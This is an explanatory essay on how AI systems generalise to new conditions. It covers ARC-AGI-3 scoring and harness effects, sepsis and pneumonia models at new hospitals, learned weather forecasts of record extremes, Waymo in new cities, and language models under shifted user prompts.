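ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't matter. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. An AI model gets the message "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and a few lines about how to reply.

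One of the public games, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player sees only coloured shapes. They might press a key, see one shape move, and conclude that it's the one they control. They then have to work out which shapes are walls, which are dangerous, and what ends the level. The player learns the basics in an easy first level, and later levels combine what they have learned.

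The games' designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games were different enough from each other. Two games probably had too much in common if a single program could play both and was less than half the combined length of two separate programs, one for each game.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished every level. ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two testers solved each one, not that a typical person can solve them all. OpenAI used the published records of play to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

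The players also had relevant experience. Most had presumably played video games, from which people learn to press every key and avoid whatever moves towards them.

### How the score works

The score depends on how many moves a player needs, compared with people who were also seeing the game for the first time. For each level that an AI system completes,

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

The human figure for each level is the median among the people who finished it. If an even number of people finished, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

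| Level | Weight | Human moves | AI moves | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 24 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 100 | 9% |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | not finished | 0% |

The score for the game is the weighted average:

(1 · 100 + 2 · 25 + 3 · 64 + 4 · 9 + 5 · 0) / 15 = 25.2%

The agent completed most of the game but gets only a quarter of the credit, because squaring greatly lowers the score for wasted moves. ARC Prize stops an agent that uses five times the human number of moves, when finishing the level would earn only 4%.

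An agent that needs fewer moves than people can score up to 115% on a level. (The printed formula would allow 132% because it squares the 1.15.) But the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent finished, so extra credit on one level can offset a slow level but not an unfinished one.

The score counts only moves in the game, not the model's training or its thinking before each move, which has no time limit. Chollet's ratio divides by both prior knowledge and experience, whereas this score measures only experience and assumes the games are equally new to everyone.

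### Keeping the games secret

For that reason, ARC Prize has published only 25 of the games. It uses 55 others, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and reserves the remaining 55 for a competition. It made the hidden games work differently from the public ones so that practice on the public games would help little.

Commercial models run on their developers' computers, so every test of one sends the semi-private games to the company that made it. ARC Prize makes these companies agree not to keep the data but admits some of it may leak over time. It also takes donations from AI companies and says donors get no special access to the hidden games.

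Public and hidden scores are hard to compare. The April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as much harder than the public ones, but according to ARC Prize's current testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private set.

The April version of the paper reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private set at the March release, 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

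### One model, two scores

The difference came from the *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its inputs, tools and memory. The dispute over the harness had started in July, when OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol was so bad at these games.

The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Each grid has 4,096 squares, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids.

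OpenAI kept the reasoning and swapped the cut-off for *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used a standard set-up, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

ARC Prize tested Astra with both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features, which for Astra meant keeping the private reasoning and using compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each reasoning level. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

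| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two widely quoted figures come from different rows. Changing the harness added about 36 points at maximum effort and about 45 at high effort. Astra scored higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness with maximum reasoning, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Small differences between the adapter scores mean little, because ARC Prize ran each setting only once.

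Oddly, the Standard score was higher with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to work through the task in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

The adapter contains no hints about the games and changes only what the model can remember. ARC Prize's account therefore suggests that critics cited in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* are wrong to say Astra's scores rely on "heavy prompt optimization". People in the tests remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapter seems to give a fairer comparison with them. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it is the same for all of them.

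A good memory isn't enough on its own. Sol had much the same help in OpenAI's experiment and scored only 38.3%, though that was on the public games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its history by writing code. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Astra's 99.9% therefore depended on both the model and its harness. The most widely shared comparison set that score against Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, still about eight times Sol's score.

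### What a solved game costs

ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or roughly $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, which is about 27 times the human rate before bonuses. All of Astra's runs cost far more than the $10,000 that ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a single run.

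A test that counts moves doesn't measure this expense. Astra is very efficient if efficiency means needing little experience of a new game, but people are far more efficient if it includes money or energy. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a tester's brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

The price of running AI systems on these tests may not stay high for long. On ARC-AGI-2, o1-pro cost $200 per task and solved almost none, while a much better model nine months later cost $2.20 per task.

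### Learning new games, or practising a familiar kind

Astra's play is good evidence that AI systems can now learn some unfamiliar tasks. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. A system that blindly tried everything would have needed far more moves.

Leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected AI to waste moves even in games it could solve. Krakauer and colleagues' account of intelligence would predict this all-or-nothing performance from a system that has found a compact idea.

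Astra's working methods fit this too. It kept notes in its own shorthand, listing where things were and which changes to make, in order. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it began the maze game by writing a program to find routes, then added others for combat and the patrols. It also wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened in the game. This is a world model in a fairly literal sense, although part of it was in files outside the network.

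The comparison with people is less impressive than it sounds, because the human testers had little reason to save moves. Pressing a key is quick and working out the best move takes effort, so trying things is often sensible. The testers earned their bonus for finishing games, regardless of how many moves they used. They might have used far fewer if each move had cost them money.

A sceptic can say that these games were no longer a new kind of task by September. ARC Prize had released three of them in July 2025 and 25 in March 2026, which gave developers time to generate thousands of imitations. ARC Prize wants its official results to cover only systems that nobody has prepared for the test, but it can't inspect what a company trained its model on. Its own account of how models came to do well on ARC-AGI-2 is a reason to suspect such preparation.

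The drop in scores from puzzles to games partly supports the sceptic. A system passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, but three months later the leading models scored below 1% on the games. If the models had acquired a general ability to learn, some of it should have carried over. However, the official harness discarded their reasoning after every move, so part of the drop may have been a failure of memory.

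Knowledge of a particular game can replace learning. Agno, a software vendor, reports that Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42% on the public games after receiving manuals that GPT-5.6 Sol had written. Someone who saw only the score wouldn't know that another model had done most of the learning.

Practice on games that imitate the test's would be a milder form of help, because the hidden games have their own rules. A person who has played hundreds of games also picks up a new one faster, though that practice would count against them in Chollet's ratio. The hidden games make it hard to believe that Astra was only repeating solutions. But only OpenAI could say how much practice Astra had with similar games, so its score can't show how well it would learn a kind of task that nobody had prepared it for.

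Even if developers were completely honest about their training data, it would still be unclear whether skill at these games predicts much about other abilities. When Sol scored 7.8%, it had already beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed and, according to OpenAI, solved long-standing problems in mathematics. A system with a high score could likewise have serious weaknesses elsewhere.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman suggested that people might look back on it as the moment when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It called Astra's result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and that it had warned from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. Aguilera Briones found that definitions based on learning new skills didn't support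 the claim that general AI had arrived, but part of the evidence was the 24% score in the 2025 competition, which is now out of date. Still, ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of what such a definition covers. In its games, the same move in the same situation always has the same result, and there is always a fixed goal to find.

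## Medical, weather and driving systems in new places and conditions

When a hospital starts using a model from elsewhere, the patients, scanners, staff and record-keeping all change at once. Nobody plans these differences, whereas ARC-AGI-3's designers decide what will be new to a system. Field studies show how much performance a system loses in such a move, but seldom which change caused the loss.

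### Judging a medical model at a new hospital

In external validation, researchers test a finished model on data from a new place or time and usually report up to three kinds of result.

*Discrimination* is how well a model ranks patients. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

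*Calibration* is how well predicted risks match what happens. Of the patients given a 20% risk, about a fifth should turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Halving every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would leave its ranking and AUC unchanged, but twice as many patients would be ill as predicted. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* reports a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that had an AUC of 0.84 on 440 patients from a Dutch teaching hospital. However, 163 of them had sepsis, about 1.5 times as many as the model predicted. The hospital's data used an older definition of sepsis, which may explain some of the excess.

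*Predictive value* is the share of alarms that are right, which is lower where the disease is rarer.

A clinic that only decides whom to see first can manage with good discrimination. A doctor who treats everyone above a 10% risk also needs good calibration, and predictive value determines how many false alarms the nurses must handle.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) knew of no earlier study that had checked whether neural networks for reading X-rays work on another hospital's images. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then measured the AUC for detecting pneumonia on new X-rays.

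| Source of training X-rays | Same source | Other training hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | | 0.815 |

Networks trained at either NIH or Mount Sinai had a clearly lower AUC when tested at the other hospital. They did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

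The 0.931 in the last row is misleading. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The pooled score is higher because pneumonia was far more common in Mount Sinai's X-rays (34.2%) than in NIH's (1.2%). As a result, about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH.

A program that ignores the lungs and scores every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would still get an AUC of about 0.86 for pneumonia. In a random pair of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH about 74% of the time (0.92 × 0.80), and the program ranks them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, and guessing ranks half of those correctly, adding about 0.12 to the AUC. Zech and colleagues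 tried such a program and got 0.861.

A network can learn this shortcut because X-rays contain many signs of where they were taken. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The clues included the labels that mark a patient's left or right side.

To test whether the difference in prevalence caused the inflated score, the researchers built training sets of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about equally well at the training hospitals and in Indiana. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the network's score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

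Of the three networks, the one trained on data from both hospitals still had the highest AUC in Indiana. The shortcut made its measured performance misleading, but there is no sign that pooling the data made it worse than the other two.

Models for detecting COVID-19 had a similar weakness. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) found high accuracy on X-rays from sources used in training and poor accuracy on others, because networks can rely on differences between X-ray machines or in how patients are positioned. A model can also lose accuracy on new patients at the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's AUC was 0.76 on one group of patients and 0.67 on a second group from the same institution, whose data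 were collected over a period that ended almost a year later.

### The Epic sepsis model and its successor

Epic Systems makes the software that many American hospitals use for patient records. In 2018 it released a model that warns staff about sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

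*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs elsewhere ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspected one. How much this helped its score would then depend on how quickly each hospital's doctors ordered antibiotics. The outcome Epic trained the model to predict also differed from a clinical diagnosis of sepsis.

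Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital, while the second trains on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 visits to four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it to its own past patients.

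| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 in its own tests, so on this measure the second version lost little or nothing at the new sites. The old version ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site, with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84. The second version also often raised an alert before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Among the cases it caught, the median lead over the first such order was 1.4 to 7.1 hours.

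Local training probably helped, but Epic also changed the type of model, its inputs and the definition of sepsis, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

The table also shows why one hospital can't simply copy another's settings. Alerting at a score of 14 in Michigan caught the same share of cases as alerting at 37 at Emory. Wong and colleagues found these scores using the test data, but a hospital has to choose its alert score in advance. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were right than in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

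Even the better version produces many false alarms. In Michigan, staff would have to assess nearly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and staff would have to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one patient who will develop sepsis in the next four hours. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeated alerts.

The test also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The patients in these cases met the definition within an hour of assessment and before a blood count was available, when Epic advises against using the scores. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

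More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, according to Epic.

### How large the drop usually is

Some failures may be famous because they are unusual, so meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give a better idea of the typical drop in performance. Several recent ones cover *radiomics*, in which software measures hundreds of features of a scan, such as texture and shape, and uses them to predict a diagnosis.

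Yesil (2026), in *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often*, describes a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* review of 39 studies with 11,558 patients. The models had to distinguish glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, from cancer that had spread there. Sensitivity fell from 88.9% in tests at the original centres to 83.8% elsewhere, and specificity fell from 83.0% to 80.7%. *Diagnostic accuracy of CT-based radiomics for predicting occult lymph node metastasis* pooled studies on predicting whether lung cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Sensitivity was 85% in internal tests and 72% in external tests, and specificity was 78% and 75%, respectively.

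A fall of a few points in sensitivity can mean a large rise in missed cases. For every 100 patients whose lung cancer had spread, the models missed 15 where they were trained and 28 elsewhere. For the brain tumours, the number rose from about 11 to 16.

Results vary widely between the studies behind these averages. The I² statistic estimates how much of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. It was 86% for specificity in the external lung tests. *Predicting T790M mutation status in non-small cell lung cancer based on radiomics* found an I² of 91% in external tests of models that predict a genetic mutation, and 83% in internal tests. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own loss in performance will be close to the average. The internal and external averages also come partly from different studies, so they don't track the same models from one place to the next.

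*Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model that predicts liver damage in children with a type of pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.914 on the training patients, 0.829 on other patients from the same hospital and 0.755 at a second hospital in the same city, Nanjing. More than half the decline occurred within the first hospital, because the model had fitted peculiarities of its training patients. The size of the further drop at the second hospital is uncertain, because only about 27 of the 640 patients there had liver damage, if it was as common as in the whole study.

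*Performance of magnetic-resonance imaging radiomics in prediction of response after neoadjuvant chemotherapy* reports a pooled AUC of 0.89 in training groups and 0.84 in validation groups. One can't attribute that difference to a change of hospital without knowing how many of the validation groups came from other hospitals.

Special training can recover some of the loss. *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a comparison of six methods for improving models' performance on unfamiliar equipment. Researchers trained models on prostate scans from all but one source and tested them on the remaining one. The best method raised the average AUC from 0.613 to 0.678, but a model with that score still ranks a pair of patients wrongly about a third of the time, so it is of limited use to a doctor.

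### What else changes when a model moves

The labels treated as correct may differ between hospitals, as the patients do. In the pneumonia study, software extracted the diagnoses from NIH's written reports, people labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand, and Zech and colleagues trained a separate program to read Mount Sinai's reports. Some of the apparent loss in performance could therefore come from differences in labelling. *Transforming sepsis management* also lists healthcare practices and data quality among the differences between hospitals. If nurses record temperatures every hour in one hospital and every six hours in another, the model will receive different data for the same patient.

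Because of such problems, O'Shea-Wheller and Murray consider most, and perhaps all, current measures of transferability severely misleading except in very constrained tasks. They cite a study of software that tracks the posture of birds in flocks, in which the models with the best benchmark scores did not give the most accurate results when researchers checked by hand. In work on skin lesions and brain scans, a model's initial accuracy did not predict how well it would resist deliberately misleading images.

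A benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a model will perform in a new place, as the pneumonia models show, but it may still reliably indicate which of two models is better. The image classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested all lost accuracy on new photographs, yet their ranking hardly changed.

O'Shea-Wheller and Murray want authors to publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold. They also recommend online tools that let people try a model on their own data before adopting it. Testing on local data is sensible, but a site may have too few cases for a precise result. The Indiana test data included only 39 pneumonia cases, so the jointly trained network's AUC there could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. A small hospital might need years to collect enough cases of a rare disease for a useful test.

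### Forecasting weather that breaks records

Weather models have much better test data, because every forecast can soon be checked against the actual weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a physics-based model called HRES, which uses equations for air, heat and water to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Newer models such as GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi learn from a reconstruction of past weather. They need much less computation to run than HRES and are often more accurate on average.

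Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested how well the learned models forecast conditions beyond any in their training data, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They divided the world's land, except Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017, the training period for most of the models. Anything more extreme in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave often set many heat records.

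Over all of 2020, most of the learned models forecast temperature and wind better than HRES. But for record-breaking values alone, HRES had smaller errors at nearly all forecast lengths. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead and shrank beyond five days.

The learned models forecast temperatures too low for heat records and too high for cold ones, and they underestimated record winds. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. HRES also tended to underestimate heat and wind records, but far less.

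### Why learned forecasts stay close to the past

One explanation is that the models have no local examples to learn from. They contain no physical laws, and Zhang and colleagues think the models' forecasts have something like a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Physical equations have no such cap. As support, the researchers cite FourCastNet, another learned model, which forecasts tropical cyclones much better when its training data includes them.

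Record-breaking weather in one place may resemble weather from other regions in a model's training data. This may be why GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well.

The other explanation is how developers train these models. Many learn to minimise the squared error, which they do by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a heatwave will bring 42°C and a 60% chance that it will miss, leaving the temperature at 36°C. The average is 38.4°C. If the local record is 40°C, the model will never forecast a new record in this situation, although one will occur four times in ten. A single run of a physics-based model shows one possible outcome, so it may well show 42°C.

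Averaging explains why a model forecasts too few records and makes them too mild, but it doesn't fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on record days. If HRES forecast the heatwave in a random 40% of cases, its average squared error on the hot days would be 0.6 × 6² = 21.6, compared with 3.6², or about 13, for the averaging model. To have smaller errors than the averaging model, HRES must either contain more information about which days will be hot or forecast extremes too often.

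It does produce too many for heat. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2022 with HRES and three learned models. The figures below follow from the paper's error rates.

| Model | Heat records forecast, per 100 that occurred | Correct | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 152 | 53 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 |
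| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast the most heat records but also raised by far the most false alarms. A test limited to days when a record occurred omits those false alarms, so it favours any model that forecasts extremes too often, a problem statisticians call the *forecaster's dilemma*. When Biegert and colleagues used a measure that counts false alarms, and can penalise them three times as heavily as misses, the learned models generally did better at longer lead times. The models' forecasts contained similar amounts of information about coming extremes, except Pangu-Weather's, which contained less. The models differed mainly in calibration.

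Overforecasting can't explain all of HRES's advantage. HRES forecast about as many cold and wind records as occurred and still missed fewer than the learned models did. Zhang and colleagues, who had anticipated the objection, also found that HRES had fewer false alarms than GraphCast for the same share of records caught. The two studies used different years and partly different versions of the models.

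A city deciding whether to open cooling centres might prefer HRES and accept two false alarms for each heat record it correctly forecasts. An electricity company that loses a lot of money on every false alarm might prefer Aurora.

### Forecasting chances instead of single values

Forecasters can avoid the problem of averaging by producing an *ensemble* of many possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two learned ensembles with the physics-based ECMWF ensemble on heat over land in 2022.

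Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the learned ensembles. Overall, records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2, one of the learned ensembles, predicted, and 1.48 times as often as the ECMWF ensemble predicted. The average of each learned ensemble was off by about 1.4 to 2.9°C on record days, and ECMWF's by 2.8 to 4.1°C.

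A standard statistical correction based on its past errors greatly improved the physics-based ensemble. Only 9% to 16% of records were then hotter than all its members had forecast. The learned ensembles still scored better overall at predicting whether a record would occur.

Zhang and colleagues expected learned ensembles to have similar trouble with records, since they train on the same history. For heat in 2022, Wessel and colleagues found that any such trouble didn't make them worse than the physics-based ensemble. They tested only one year and one variable, so their result doesn't cover cold or wind, and they don't claim that the models can extrapolate without limit. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) covers more variables and finds that learned models usually have more potential to predict extremes than physics-based models,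 after a statistical correction removes their systematic errors. Uncorrected forecasts will usually be less accurate than this potential suggests.

Which events count as records depends on the dataset. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard estimates of the weather in 2022. One contained 795,818 heat records and the other 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. The learned ensembles clearly did better than ECMWF's on the first dataset, on which they had been partly trained, but results on the second were mixed. The learned ensembles also did better when tested against readings from 5,778 weather stations, where 50% to 52% of records exceeded every ensemble member, compared with 62% to 63% for ECMWF's.

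### Driverless taxis in new cities

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Before opening in a new city, it maps the streets and drives them with a person behind the wheel. Moving to a new city changes the maps, the local traffic laws, the weather and the staff who assist the cars remotely, as well as how other drivers behave.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) compares driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025 with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries. The researchers work for Waymo, but the company must report its crashes to the federal road-safety regulator, so others can check the count, though it is harder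 to estimate how often people would have crashed on the same streets.

This is a considerable success, and it covers more than one city. But it is weak evidence about the newest cities, because most of the miles came from places where Waymo had driven for years. Suppose people have one serious crash every five million miles. A fleet that is no safer than people would have an 82% chance of driving its first million miles in a new city without a serious crash. A fleet would need to drive about 15 million miles without one before its record was strong evidence that it was safer than people.

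Crash rates can also miss dangerous behavior that hasn't yet hurt anyone. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around it. The regulator opened an investigation the next month. Austin's school district counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses that school year, including five after the company had updated its software to fix the problem. Waymo issued a software recall in December.

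School buses are common in the United States, and the car in Atlanta did stop at first, but it apparently had difficulty determining when it could move again. The repeated cases in Austin also show that a company's first repair may not cover every situation where an error occurs.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company says they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it's safe to go. With so many lights out, these requests piled up, cars waiting for a reply blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service.

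The cars were familiar with dead traffic lights and usually handled them. But so many failed at once that the cars overloaded the staff who served the whole fleet. Human drivers also make mistakes in a power cut, but they don't all depend on the same staff for help. Testing one car at one junction, however often, would not have revealed this problem. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with dead lights more decisively.

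## Language models and agents in everyday use

A sepsis model or a driverless taxi is built for one task, so its developers can at least try to list the conditions it should handle. A general-purpose language model is used for whatever its users ask, from poems to tax advice. Users also choose how to phrase a request, what to leave out and what to do with the answer, so a task can go wrong even when the model is capable of it.

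### When the users change

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) examines how well a model performs when its users differ from the people whose prompts it learned from. The study uses WildChat, about a million prompts from people who got free use of OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for their data. It divides the English prompts by date, region (such as California, Paris or Tokyo) and type of user (how early people started and how much they wrote).

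They then took three publicly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and fine-tuned copies on prompts from different groups, along with the answers OpenAI's models had given. This produced 81 models for 192 combinations of training group and test group. In each combination, they compared the model with one trained on the same kind of prompts as the test group's. For example, a model trained on prompts from Tokyo and one trained on prompts from California might both answer the same 100 prompts from California. GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie.

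| What differed | Similarity of prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The similarity score, called MAUVE, runs from 0 to 1. Two random samples of WildChat prompts scored 0.96.

Seegmiller and Preum report "large performance drops (73% average loss)" in their summary. The 73% is the average of the "Lost" column, which gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the other model's answer. It is easy to misread as a 73% fall in accuracy. A good answer can still lose to a slightly better one, and the study doesn't show how many of the losing answers were wrong or useless.

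Two equally good models would each lose about half of the comparisons that weren't ties, so that is the right baseline for a loss rate, not zero. In the tests over time, that baseline is about 41%, and the actual loss rate, 44%, is only slightly worse. The effect tended to grow as the time between training and test increased.

The results for users and regions are much more lopsided, and the similarity scores don't explain why. Prompts from different types of user scored as more alike than prompts from different times, yet the models lost twice as often across user types as over time. One likely reason is that in the tests over time, both models were trained on the same early months, and the rival was also trained on later ones. In the other tests, the two models' training prompts came from separate groups.

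Repetition may also have helped the rival models. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that frequent users often sent the same template repeatedly with small changes. The researchers kept the test prompts out of the training data, but near copies could have remained, and a model trained on one version of a template has a large advantage on the next. Some of the regional difference may be due to language, because one of the Paris examples is in French, although the study was meant to use only English.

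The models had no earlier training in following instructions and learned it only from these prompts. The result therefore matters for a company that fine-tunes a small model on its first customers' requests. The study didn't test the largest commercial models, which learn from far more varied requests. Size alone made no difference within the range the study tested, since the 14-billion-parameter model lost about as often as the smaller ones.

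### What a chatbot knows and what its user learns

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including cases of gallstones, pneumonia and a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

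The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of three language models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

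| | Best response, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition came up in a user's conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

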